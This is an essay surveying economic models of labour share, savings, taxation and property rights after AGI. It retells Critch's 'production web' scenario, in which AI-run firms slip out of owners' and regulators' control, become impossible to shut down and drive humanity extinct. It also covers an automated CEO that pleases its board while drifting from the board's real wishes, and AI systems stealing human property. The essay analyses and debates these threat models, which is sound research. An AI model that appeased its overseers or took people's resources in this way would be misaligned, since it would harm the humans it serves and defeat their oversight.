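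Suppose a person earns $50 a day and needs 100 kilowatt-hours a day, counting the energy used to make their food and goods. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, this energy costs $20. If data centres can earn $1 from each kilowatt-hour and bid the price up to that level, it costs $100. The person may still have a comparative advantage in something, but can no longer live on the income from it. Smith's own comparison is with horses. Their feed became cheaper after motor vehicles arrived, but the land for their stables and the human time spent caring for them had become worth more elsewhere.

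Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit. Turning energy into computing power takes chip factories, and the cost of a factory doubles every four years by a rule of thumb called Rock's Law. Smith also expects governments to tax AI's owners or restrict their use of energy before people starve. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he described it as a case for some limit on the land and energy that data centres take. On this view, well-paid work may depend on people still having the political influence to pass and enforce such a law, in which case their jobs could not be what secures that influence.

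### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Smith's essay assumes that AI can already do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how an economy might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs for each task. Automation starts with simple tasks and moves up. Some tasks always remain for people if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, but machines eventually do them all if the finite capabilities of human brains set a limit.

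In the baseline AGI scenario summarised in Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages collapse, the labour share (the fraction of total income paid for human work) falls dramatically, and the economy settles into growth of 18% a year. In a more aggressive scenario, this happens sooner.

Wages collapse late because, as long as one essential step needs a person, every additional machine makes that step more valuable. Once machines can do that step too, a worker's labor is worth only as much as the computing power that would replace it. As Smith points out in discussing the model, whether wages soar or collapse therefore depends on whether a few tasks remain that only people can do.

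Korinek and Suh also considered reserving jobs such as priest and judge for humans even after machines can do them. Enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce and wages rising, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output.

Kulveit and colleagues based the only chart in their paper on the baseline scenario. Others have since questioned the more hopeful scenario, in which some tasks always remain for people. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, reports the objection that high wages are a reason to automate. The few tasks left to people would be the best paid, and so the most profitable to automate. Later work has also shifted its focus from whether machines will automate the last task to which tasks growth depends on.

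### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes this distinction the centre of a model of the long run. For each type of work, the amount completed is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to that work, and α is the computing power needed to do what one person does. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every type of work, including physical work and therapy, so that enough computing power can replace anyone. The other assumption is that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

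Work is a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without ever more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics, national security and decision making. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it and without an unlimited rise in its price. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, literature, crafts, customer support, judicial work and academic economics may be supplementary.

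AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it too. If only people grew food while the output of everything else rose a thousandfold, food would become so valuable that moving computing power into farming would be profitable. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because when one trading partner is vastly larger than the other, the larger one ends up producing both goods. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, since computing power has better uses.

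In the simplest case all work is a bottleneck. Let A be the extra output from one more unit of computing power, and C the computing power it would take to replace the whole workforce. Once AI does some of everything, total output is

Y = A × (Q + C),

where Q now stands for all computing power. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace them, just as the human doctor's ceiling was a fifth of what a unit of computing power could earn. The labour share is C/(Q + C). Since C stays the same while Q grows, the share goes to zero.

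For example, suppose each unit of computing power earns €1,000 a year and it takes 50 units to replace one worker. A million workers would then earn €50,000 a year each.

| Units of computing power | Wage | Total income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | €50,000 | €100 billion | 50% |
| 5 billion | €50,000 | €5.05 trillion | 1% |
| 500 billion | €50,000 | €500 trillion | 0.01% |

Nobody's pay falls anywhere in this table. Supplementary work does not change the outcome, because firms would automate it if its wages rose above the cost of the computing power that could do it. Smith's $300 haircut is possible only while a haircut from a robot costs more than that or customers refuse one.

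Wages can even grow while labour's share of income disappears. In an extension of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, which makes all production more efficient. The formula for output in this version implies that wages rise in step with technology. If computing power grows by 30% a year and technology by 10%, wages grow by about 10% and output by about 40%, so labour's share shrinks by about a quarter each year.

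How soon the share becomes small depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. Restrepo uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and puts the economy's current peak computing capacity at about 10^21. Even at the low end, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10^24, thousands of times that capacity. If computing power doubled every year, machines would match the human total in about thirteen years, and ten years later people would account for about 0.1% of the combined total. At the high end, both dates would be about ten years later. These dates also assume that AI can do all bottleneck work by then.

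### Would workers really be no worse off?

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. In the proof, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a competitive economy they could not gain by moving, because a gain would mean their labour was being wasted. They must therefore already earn at least as much as before.

The result applies to workers as a group, and some of them can still lose a great deal. If limited computing power holds automation back, wages adjust gradually. If limited AI methods hold it back, the computing power needed to automate a job is already available when someone works out how to do it, and pay in that job can drop suddenly. The wage collapse Korinek and Suh describe is consistent with the result, since total wages can fall a long way from a peak reached during the transition and still be above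 where they started.

The proof also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If production needs land or energy, the zone without AI has to compete for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails, but expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply and because people own the land and would collect its rising rents. The second reason is less reassuring for people who own no land. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* raises the further problem that people who stop cooperating with AI may not be able to return to what they had before.

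*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes the assumption that computing power grows forever. If computing power has a maximum, and replacing the people in some essential physical job would take more than that maximum, people keep part of the job permanently. The labour share then need not vanish, but this depends on the limit being permanent.

### When buyers want a person

Restrepo believes that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch, and asks who would insist on a human therapist when the alternative is a tireless team of experts who know the patient perfectly. The strongest reply is that the human is part of what people are buying in Imas's relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and art. Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), calls such goods "human-intrinsic". For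 example, a robot can't replace a human pianist for an audience that came to hear a human play, however well the robot plays.

Trammell shows that even a mild taste of this kind could push the labour share towards 100%. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods each person has and L the amount of human service. Satisfaction is

U = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can contribute up to 10 units of satisfaction and human service at most 1. Prices follow the value of the last unit of each, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human service. If L stays at 1, people spend 9% of their money on human service when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because machine goods become so plentiful that one more is nearly worthless, while hours of human attention stay limited. In the two-good model's terms, the elasticity of substitution has fallen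 below 1.

Imas argues that real tastes lean this way as people get richer. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for things like eating out, entertainment and education. Imas explains this by arguing that people want what others want and cannot have, a desire that is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with others. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not get it.

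That finding suggests that people value exclusivity, which is different from valuing human work. The art-print experiment connects the two, since being the only copy added more value to human-made prints than to AI-generated ones. Other studies find a weaker preference for human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was AI-written rated it lower, but they spent as much time reading it and would pay just as much to finish it. Columbia Business School describes research in which people valued human-made art more highly when they saw it alongside art labelled as AI-made, but not when nobody mentioned AI. Consumers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study would not pay more for a game designed by a person.

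None of these experiments tested nursing or teaching, which matter far more to Imas's case than prints and stories. Imas estimates that nearly 50 million people work in the more relational parts of the American economy. But nobody knows how much of a nurse's pay is for being human and how much is for skills that only humans have so far. If robot nurses made fewer mistakes than human ones, some patients would still want a person at the bedside but might let a robot give some of their injections.

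### Trammell's case for a falling labour share

Despite his example, Trammell concludes that the labour share will probably go to zero in the long run. Minerals, natural beaches and flight paths for private jets would stay scarce, as human attention would, and people could spend their money on those instead. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, about the same as arts, entertainment and recreation, where wages come to less than 0.6% of GDP. People may also never have enough of some things that machines provide, such as extra years of life, or military power when a rival is also arming.

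Time is another obstacle, because people can't spend an evening at a human concert and also spend it on something else. Suppose an hour with human performers is always worth 1 unit of enjoyment, while an hour of machine entertainment is worth 0.5 today and 2 later. Once the machine entertainment is worth more than 1 unit an hour, people stop going to the concerts even if the tickets are free. Trammell points out that most people would not go back to travelling by horse at any price.

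Trammell disagrees with Imas mainly about new products. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. People invented cars and smartphones instead, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, although many people loved it and its maker could limit supply. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the spending of today's rich may not show how people will spend in the future, because nobody has yet invented the things they would rather buy.

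Imas thinks performers are too narrow an example. Care and education are large sectors, and rich people today buy human services even though they have many machine-made goods to choose from. Imas expects the labour share to stay substantial even if it falls. Imas and Trammell both cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods, but that technology pushed the labour share down anyway. This history supports Trammell's view that the labour share would fall. It is weaker evidence about how far the share would fall, because machines have never been able to do a carer's whole job.

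Tastes alone could keep the labour share high only if people wanted human service in a large part of what they buy, and kept refusing machine substitutes as these got better. They would also have to tire of machine-made goods faster than AI systems invented new ones. And the owners of computing power would have to spend their income instead of reinvesting it, because building data centres creates no demand for human performers such as pianists. Even then, Trammell warns, a few star entertainers could receive most of the wages.

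Governments could also raise labour's share of income by reserving jobs for people or buying more services that rely on human labour. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) treats the economy's labour share as an average of the shares in the private sector and in public services, weighted by sector size. If labour receives 20% of private income and 70% of public-service income, and public services are a fifth of the economy, the overall share is 30%. Expanding public services to half the economy raises it to 45%. If automation then cuts labour's share of public-service income to 30%, the overall share falls to 25%, so the policy works only while public services continue to employ people.

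### Having a job without making decisions

Suppose a hospital employs 900 nurses and 100 doctors and managers. The doctors and managers decide which patients to admit, how to treat them, whom to hire and what to charge. An AI system then replaces them and makes all these decisions. Patients like human nurses, so the hospital hires 400 more and raises nurses' pay by a fifth. Employment has risen from 1,000 to 1,300, but people no longer decide what the hospital does.

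Restrepo's examples suggest the same division of labour across the whole economy. Restrepo lists decision making among the bottleneck work that AI eventually takes on, and hospitality among the work it may leave to people. Managers and staff already divide work in a similar way. According to Fortune (2026), Starbucks says it will expand its use of AI where this helps staff and customers, and move on from it where it does not. Baristas benefit if the company concludes that customers want more of them, but the baristas do not make that judgement.

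Some relational jobs do carry authority. Korinek and Suh list judges among the jobs that a society might reserve for humans, and a judge who decides cases has influence as well as employment. That influence is lost if the judge only reads out verdicts that an AI system has drafted. To preserve human influence, laws that reserve occupations for people would therefore also need to ensure that those people make the decisions.

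A strike by the nurses, or even by the whole relational sector, would mainly hurt other people, because people are the sector's customers. AI-run firms that trade with one another could carry on, unlike the data centres that depended on the grid crew. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, whereas in the world of the model "we would not be missed".

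Returning jobs from AI to humans could also be slow. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, until computing power becomes so valuable elsewhere that human doctors are worth hiring again. By then the medical schools would have declined, and patients who wanted human doctors back in charge would face a shortage of trained people, like a town whose waterworks engineers had all retired.

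## Human owners and firms that reinvest everything

People who can no longer earn a wage can still live on what they own. If humans own every AI-run firm on the day wages disappear, they receive all the profits, and nurses and cabinetmakers could retire on their dividends. The share of the economy they keep after that depends on how much of the profit they spend, how much newcomers take from them, and whether the firms continue to serve their owners.

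### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which firms gradually stop serving any humans. Technology companies begin by selling a management assistant, software that can both use language and plan. It reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle some quarrels between colleagues. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so automated management spreads to nearly every industry, sometimes replacing even the chief executive.

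The most automated companies also negotiate faster and more inventively than the rest. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can make everything they need, so this "production web" could keep operating even if every company outside it closed. Most of its human workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

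For a while people do well, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But its companies switch to digital currencies because human-managed banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Boards of directors still exist but can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts offer little help because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from the low prices.

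By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and less and less of what they make benefits humans. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

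Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. In every version, people lose influence over decisions long before they lose their comforts. Every version also ends the same way, because competition to produce more pushes events in the same direction whoever takes each step.

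### Why would the shareholders lose?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the story in the comments under the post. He argued that humans own these companies, and that a company whose AI systems really work for its shareholders can automate as fully as any other, trade in the same network, and still pay its owners the proceeds. He could not see where the goal of benefiting shareholders would disappear. If food and oxygen became desperately scarce, AI systems working for people would put as much effort into securing them as into supplying the factories with electricity.

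Critch answered with the example of a board and its automated chief executive. At first the board meets regularly with the AI and corrects decisions it dislikes. The meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the AI to make decisions without meeting first. It does so even if the AI warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would prefer that they all slow down together, but nobody manages to arrange it.

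Christiano considers this a plain case of misalignment, because the AI keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants. On that view, AI systems that reliably do what their owners want would prevent most of what happens in the story. Critch sees it as a failure of bargaining among the owners, which better AI systems would not fix on their own.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, largely sided with Christiano. He argued that governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that honest AI advisers would tell leaders what was coming. He also thought the powers that could force a slowdown were few enough to bargain with one another. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century.

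Christiano's objection seems strong against the story as told, since Critch never shows a particular decision by which an AI loyal to its owners would ruin them. The objection is weaker if loyalty to owners does not guarantee loyalty to people. As another commenter noted, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in.

### What spending costs

Even owners who keep full control of their firms have to spend something on living, and they can't reinvest what they spend. Critch thinks that entities that plan only to acquire more resources tend to win against those that also want other things, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano thought they would win only "very, very slowly", because keeping people safe and comfortable takes so few resources. In Christiano's example, the average savings rate is 99% and one owner saves 95%. That owner's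 share has fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

If wealth grows in proportion to the share of returns saved, the loss is smaller than that. When the whole economy grows by a factor of G, an owner who saves a fraction s of their returns while the average is S sees their wealth grow by a factor of

G^(s/S).

With G at 10,000, s at 0.95 and S at 0.99, the owner's wealth grows about 6,900-fold, so they keep 69% of their original share. The economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold before they lost half of their original share.

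The owner can lose half their share if they spend a fraction of their total wealth each year, and not only of that year's returns. Suppose the owner keeps 95% of their wealth each year and everyone else keeps 99%. The owner's share then shrinks by about 4% a year and halves in 17 years, so the economy would have to grow by about 72% a year to reach 10,000 times its size by then. At 10% a year, reaching that size would take 97 years and leave the owner with less than 2% of their original share. For the same total growth, spending out of wealth therefore reduces the owner's share much more when the economy grows slowly.

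Most people are nowhere near as thrifty as the owner in the example. Christiano mentioned in the same exchange that the world saves only about 25% of its income, while power-seeking entities would save nearly all of theirs. Spending a fraction of returns, owners would compare with full reinvestors as follows once the reinvestors' wealth had grown 10,000-fold:

| Share of returns saved | Growth of the owner's wealth | Ratio to the reinvestors' wealth, compared with the start |
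|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,300 times | 63% |
| 75% | 1,000 times | 10% |
| 50% | 100 times | 1% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

At a savings rate of 25%, by the time human wealth has grown tenfold, its ratio to the reinvestors' wealth has fallen a thousandfold. If humans and reinvestors each start with half of everything, humans end up with 0.1%. Even if the reinvestors start with only 1%, humans end up with 9%.

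The 25% figure is probably too low for people who live off their capital, because it covers all income, including wages that households need for rent and food. But only the rich can save 95%. At a return of 10% a year, a family with €1 million receives €100,000 and would have €5,000 to live on after saving 95%. A family with €100 million would have €500,000.

So even if Christiano is right about humanity's total share, a few rich families might hold most of it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predict roughly this. They expect that once machines can fully replace labour, nearly everything will end up with those who were wealthiest at the transition, or their heirs, and specifically with those among them who save most and invest for the highest long-run returns. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little saved at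 the transition might be unable to support themselves afterwards. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

### What newcomers take

Beren Millidge, who thinks people could be happy with a tiny share of the universe, has also explained how their share might become that small. In a period of rapid change, most growth happens in new firms, and existing owners can't buy a share of every one. They also can't tell in advance how much a newcomer will earn from their money, so they can't charge for all of it. Millidge compares these owners to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital when industrialisation began. In an AI economy, the newcomers could be AI systems that build up wealth of their own.

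If newcomers take 1% of the total in each round of growth, the original owners still hold 37% after 100 rounds, but if newcomers take 50%, the original owners hold only 0.1% after ten. Millidge thinks today's incumbents probably capture less than half of new value, which would make the faster decline more realistic.

These figures depend on the length of a round, which Millidge doesn't specify. They also apply the loss to everything the incumbents own, although a new firm mostly takes a part of the new wealth. If newcomers take 1% of the incumbents' returns and everyone reinvests all they receive, the incumbents still have 91% of the economy after 10,000-fold growth. If newcomers take half of the returns, the incumbents have 1%, the same share they would have if they lost nothing to newcomers but spent half of their returns.

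It also matters whether the newcomers are human, because humanity as a whole loses nothing when a human founder gets rich at the expense of older fortunes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no apparent reason for competition to push people to let AI systems own capital, since a human can tell an AI to make as much money as possible on the human's behalf and never check on it. Trammell and Patel go further and expect the turnover of fortunes to slow down, because the entrepreneurs of the future will be pieces of capital that somebody owns and bequeaths. Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger if AI systems can hold property.

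### Taxing the reinvestors

Christiano's reply to the savings problem was that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than the small gap in the example. A permanent tax can indeed stop the decline. Suppose humans save 25% of their income, firms owned by no human reinvest all their after-tax returns, and governments take a fraction t of those returns and give it to people. The firms' wealth grows at 1 − t times the rate of return. Human wealth grows at the same pace once its ratio to the firms' wealth reaches

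0.25t/(0.75 − t),

as long as t is below 75%. A tax of 1% then leaves humans with 0.3% of all wealth, a tax of 10% with about 4%, and a tax of 50% with a third.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how high such a tax should be once autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use much of it themselves. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then raise little, so they consider taxing the AI systems' capital directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock, because whatever people take now can't multiply for later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%. If that capital earned 10% a year, people would receive 40% of its returns, and it would still grow by 6%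 a year.

Governments would have to collect the tax, though, and low-tax countries could outgrow high-tax ones, just as countries with loose rules outgrow strict ones in the version of Critch's story with automated banks. Christiano accepts that low-tax countries might gain ground but expects this to take even longer than the effect of unequal saving. Trammell and Patel think that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or at least on capital income, could keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

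Depending on such a tax could also change politics. David Duvenaud, in the interview with Wiblin, points out that when everyone lives on payments from a fixed pot, one person's gain is another's loss, so people have a reason to argue that their neighbours' way of life deserves less support. He also expects that if a third or more of the population had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would feel they had to restrict protest to survive. Citizens would then lose the means of defending a tax they had come to depend on. A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, adds that people may let a culture made by AI persuade them to cede control.

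### Investing like the reinvestors

Humans could also save as much as their competitors do. Christiano asked why people who care about human flourishing would lose to people who care about power if both groups invest their money and differ only in what they plan to do with it later. If both save everything and earn the same return, neither grows richer relative to the other. Critch worries that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in the power-maximising firms or copy them, which would increase the number of such firms whatever the investors hoped to do with the money.

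Equal returns are also hard to get. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, and small investors mostly can't buy into these firms. The sultan of Oman can invest directly in the AI company xAI, but an ordinary American can't do so through a retirement account. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, typically their own homes. An old house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots or data centres, so its owner will probably miss most of the gains from the boom.

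People who do own shares in a firm that never pays a dividend have so far gained wealth only on paper. They can live on it if they can sell the shares or make the firm pay out, but ownership alone may not give them enough control to do either.

### AI agents for human owners

People who can't keep up with the machine economy might be able to rely on their own AI systems to do so for them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects superhuman AI to invest people's money well, provided the AI is not secretly working against them. At worst, it suggests, a country's leaders could stay in a bunker while their AI systems compete ferociously above ground, then come out and take control of whatever the systems had won. This would keep some humans in control, but not humanity as a whole.

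Jan Kulveit disagrees in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, arguing that companies and states would get AI representatives too. In his example, an individual sues a very large company. The company already has better lawyers, but humans still do its thinking, so a clever opponent can outwit it. If both sides use AI, the individual relies on a cheap model while the company runs the best one available, with as much computing power as the case is worth. The company's many AI systems can also share information and pursue a single strategy, while the representatives of a million individuals have a million different sets of instructions.

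One commenter replied that AI representatives with some shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Another proposed that the government run an equally powerful AI representative for every citizen and have the representatives debate as a giant parliament. That would fix the inequality as long as the government also kept anyone from running a stronger system outside the parliament. Kulveit thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state designed to keep them powerful. There is little evidence either way. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal strength bargain, but cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

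### Relying on property law

All of these remedies assume that humans can keep what they own. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues for relying on law. When people choose a country to retire to, they look for low prices, company they like and safety from theft, and don't much mind what the locals value. Hanson thinks humanity will be in the same position once robots are vastly more capable than people. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, he expects humanity's "retirement income" to buy "a comfortable if not central place".

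*Might law save us from uncaring AI* opens with the obvious objection that a much stronger party would seem to profit from taking someone's property whenever it is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. If the owners are humans who produce nothing, the only deterrent is the cost of taking the property.

In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan, the chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize tries to explain what would stop AI systems from stealing humans' property. Assadi points out that the other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide up Alaskans' property, worth about a trillion dollars, but then everybody would wonder who was next and have less reason to work or invest. After the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80%. Assadi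 proposes giving AI systems their own property so that they too would have something to lose. If humans were robbed, the least capable AI systems would expect the same to happen to them.

Filan doubts that this protects people who produce nothing. Alaskans do useful work, and AI systems could agree to rob only those who don't. Assadi answers that every AI system will eventually become obsolete and will then want to keep its savings. That argument works if AI keeps improving and old systems can't be upgraded to match new ones. Filan suspects that AI systems would be much easier to upgrade than people. An AI system that expects to stay useful forever has less reason to worry about what happens to those who are no longer useful.

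Even if Assadi is right, secure property rights protect what people have but don't stop their share of total wealth from shrinking. A commenter in the discussion of *AI rights for human safety* accepts this and compares humans to South Korea, which is poorer per person than the United States but very rich by its own past standards.

Kulveit is more sceptical of this whole approach, and complains in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that economists change a few parameters and assume that the basic structure of the economy survives. The savings arithmetic depends on that assumption too, since it requires a share certificate to be as binding after 10,000-fold growth as before.

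### When a small share becomes an absolute loss

A shrinking share of wealth can become an absolute loss when land prices rise, as it did for the workshop when its rent rose as fast as the whole economy. Suppose the supply of land is fixed and land always makes up the same fraction of total wealth. Once total wealth has grown 10,000-fold, a hectare costs 10,000 times as much. Owners who saved 25% of their returns can buy ten times as much of any good whose price has not changed, but only a thousandth as much land. If they could once buy ten hectares, they can now buy 100 square metres. Owners who saved 95% can still buy about six hectares.

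Under these assumptions, the amount of land people can buy shrinks in proportion to their share of total wealth, so relative disempowerment in money means absolute disempowerment in land. The same would be true of energy if its supply stopped growing. But land prices may not rise that far. If firms put their solar panels in deserts or in orbit, land might become only ten times as expensive, and even the owners who saved 25% could buy as much as before. Land is plentiful in some places today. Trammell and Patel note that the price of the median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, but that land might become much more valuable once solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

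People who own land gain when its price rises, as long as they can afford to keep it. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing land, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land there is. If land prices rose 10,000-fold, a plot worth €100,000 today would be worth €1 billion, and a tax of 1% a year would cost €10 million. A family whose other savings had grown from €1 million to €10 million would use them all up in one payment, unless the government returned the revenue to people. The family could sell the plot for enough to buy an enormous amount of anything except land.

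A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author has compared the position of human owners to that of a troop of monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. The monkeys have humans to speak for them, and some own index funds. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until the monkeys have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

A counterargument is that keeping humans alive is very cheap. In a LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world GDP. If GDP grew 10,000-fold, that cost would fall to a millionth of GDP if food prices stayed the same, but would remain at 1% if they rose as fast as total wealth. By then, humans who began with half of all wealth and saved 25% of their returns would receive about 0.1% of GDP, a tenth of what they would need for food at those higher prices. Even if only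 a tenth of the cost of food rose with total wealth, food would take their entire income.

Another commenter objected that people want to live as comfortably as they do today, which costs much more than food. The first commenter replied that humans who kept control of AI could cheaply provide for everyone else. That is probably true, but everyone else would then be living on gifts. Christiano considered ways a habitable environment could become very expensive relative to GDP and found none of them plausible.

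The arithmetic supports Christiano's view if human owners save nearly as much as their competitors, or if firms can find land and energy in places where people don't live. It supports Critch's if owners keep spending most of their returns and firms compete with people for the same land and energy. People also need things that have no price or owner, such as the oxygen in the air. A farmer can refuse to sell a field, but property law of the kind Hanson recommends wouldn't protect oxygen unless people still had enough influence to limit pollution and make AI-run firms obey the limits.

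## Two models of humans and AI that may stop needing them

People can make AI-run firms obey a pollution limit if the firms need something from them or if people can punish disobedience. Two papers from November 2026 model what happens as AI systems outgrow both kinds of leverage. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni treats humanity and AI as two sides bargaining over resources and asks when humans end up better off than before AI. Lo and Zhao treat humans and AI as two populations that affect each other's growth and ask when both survive. Because Mohseni mostly measures how well people live, and Lo and Zhao count how many people there are, a good result in either model can leave humans with very little influence.

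### What humans can bargain for

Mohseni's model has one unit of resources to divide between humans and AI.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The share of resources that humans receive |
| κ | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help |
| α | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1 |
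| s | The productivity of resources in human hands, which is 1 before AI |
| x_h | The share that makes humans as well off as before AI |
| x̄ | The share that keeps human work and institutions going |

In the paper's calculations, human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans have and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, x and s are both 1, so welfare is about 0.63. With AI, humans have the same welfare when their share is x_h = 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people can live as well as before on a tenth of them.

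Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all, so α is 0. If it keeps everything and does without human help, it achieves θκ. If it leaves a share x to humans and they keep working, it achieves κ(1 − x). Sharing is better for the AI only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans need more than x_h to be better off than before, and at least x̄ to keep working. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if

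θ < 1 − x_h and θ < 1 − x̄.

For example, let s be 10 and x̄ be 5%, and suppose the AI would lose half its output without people. Both sides then gain from any deal that gives humans between 10% and 50% of resources. If robots take over more of the work and θ rises to 0.92, the AI still gains by giving people between 5% and 8%, but that is too little to restore their old welfare.

Capability κ does not appear in the condition because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without a deal. An AI that becomes a thousand times as capable but still loses half its output without people has as much reason to pay them as before. Comparative advantage implies that humans add something, so that θ is below 1, but it does not guarantee that the condition holds, because what they add may be worth less than the share they need.

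If AI makes resources in human hands 1,000 times as productive, people can match their old welfare with 0.1% of resources. A deal then remains possible until θ reaches 0.999, as long as such a small share also keeps their work going. If people receive 0.2%, their welfare rises from 0.63 to 0.86. Under Mohseni's definition, this relationship benefits both sides, although AI systems control 99.8% of resources.

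Mohseni does not claim that pre-AI welfare is the right standard, and notes that using a standard of fair division would change the verdict on some outcomes. By the standard of retained influence, humans in this example occupy a marginal niche. They also have little prospect of bargaining their way out, because an uncaring AI never gives them more than it would lose without them, which is 1% of resources at θ = 0.99.

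### Why a possible deal may be a bad one

Humans may not get a good deal even when one is possible. In bargaining theory, what each side receives depends partly on what would happen if talks failed, and failure could leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Suppose it would halve their welfare from 0.63 to 0.32. With s at 10 and x̄ at 5%, an AI with all the bargaining power pays people 5%, just enough to keep them working. Their welfare is then 0.39, well below what it was before AI, but they accept because failed talks would leave them with less. This can happen even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

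Some proposals for cooperation with AI don't account for this possibility. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* expresses the hope that coalitions of humans and AI will efficiently reach Pareto-improving agreements, which make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The 5% deal is Pareto-improving compared with a breakdown, but not compared with life before AI.

Mohseni also traces an illustrative path along which the AI's independence and bargaining power both rise. With s at 3, a good deal remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67, but humans stop getting one at about 0.34. In a wider test of 16,384 parameter combinations, a deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of cases, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. Those percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not forecasts.

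Competition between AI systems for human partners would help people by bidding up their share. But no system would bid more than 1 − θ, so the gain disappears as AI becomes independent.

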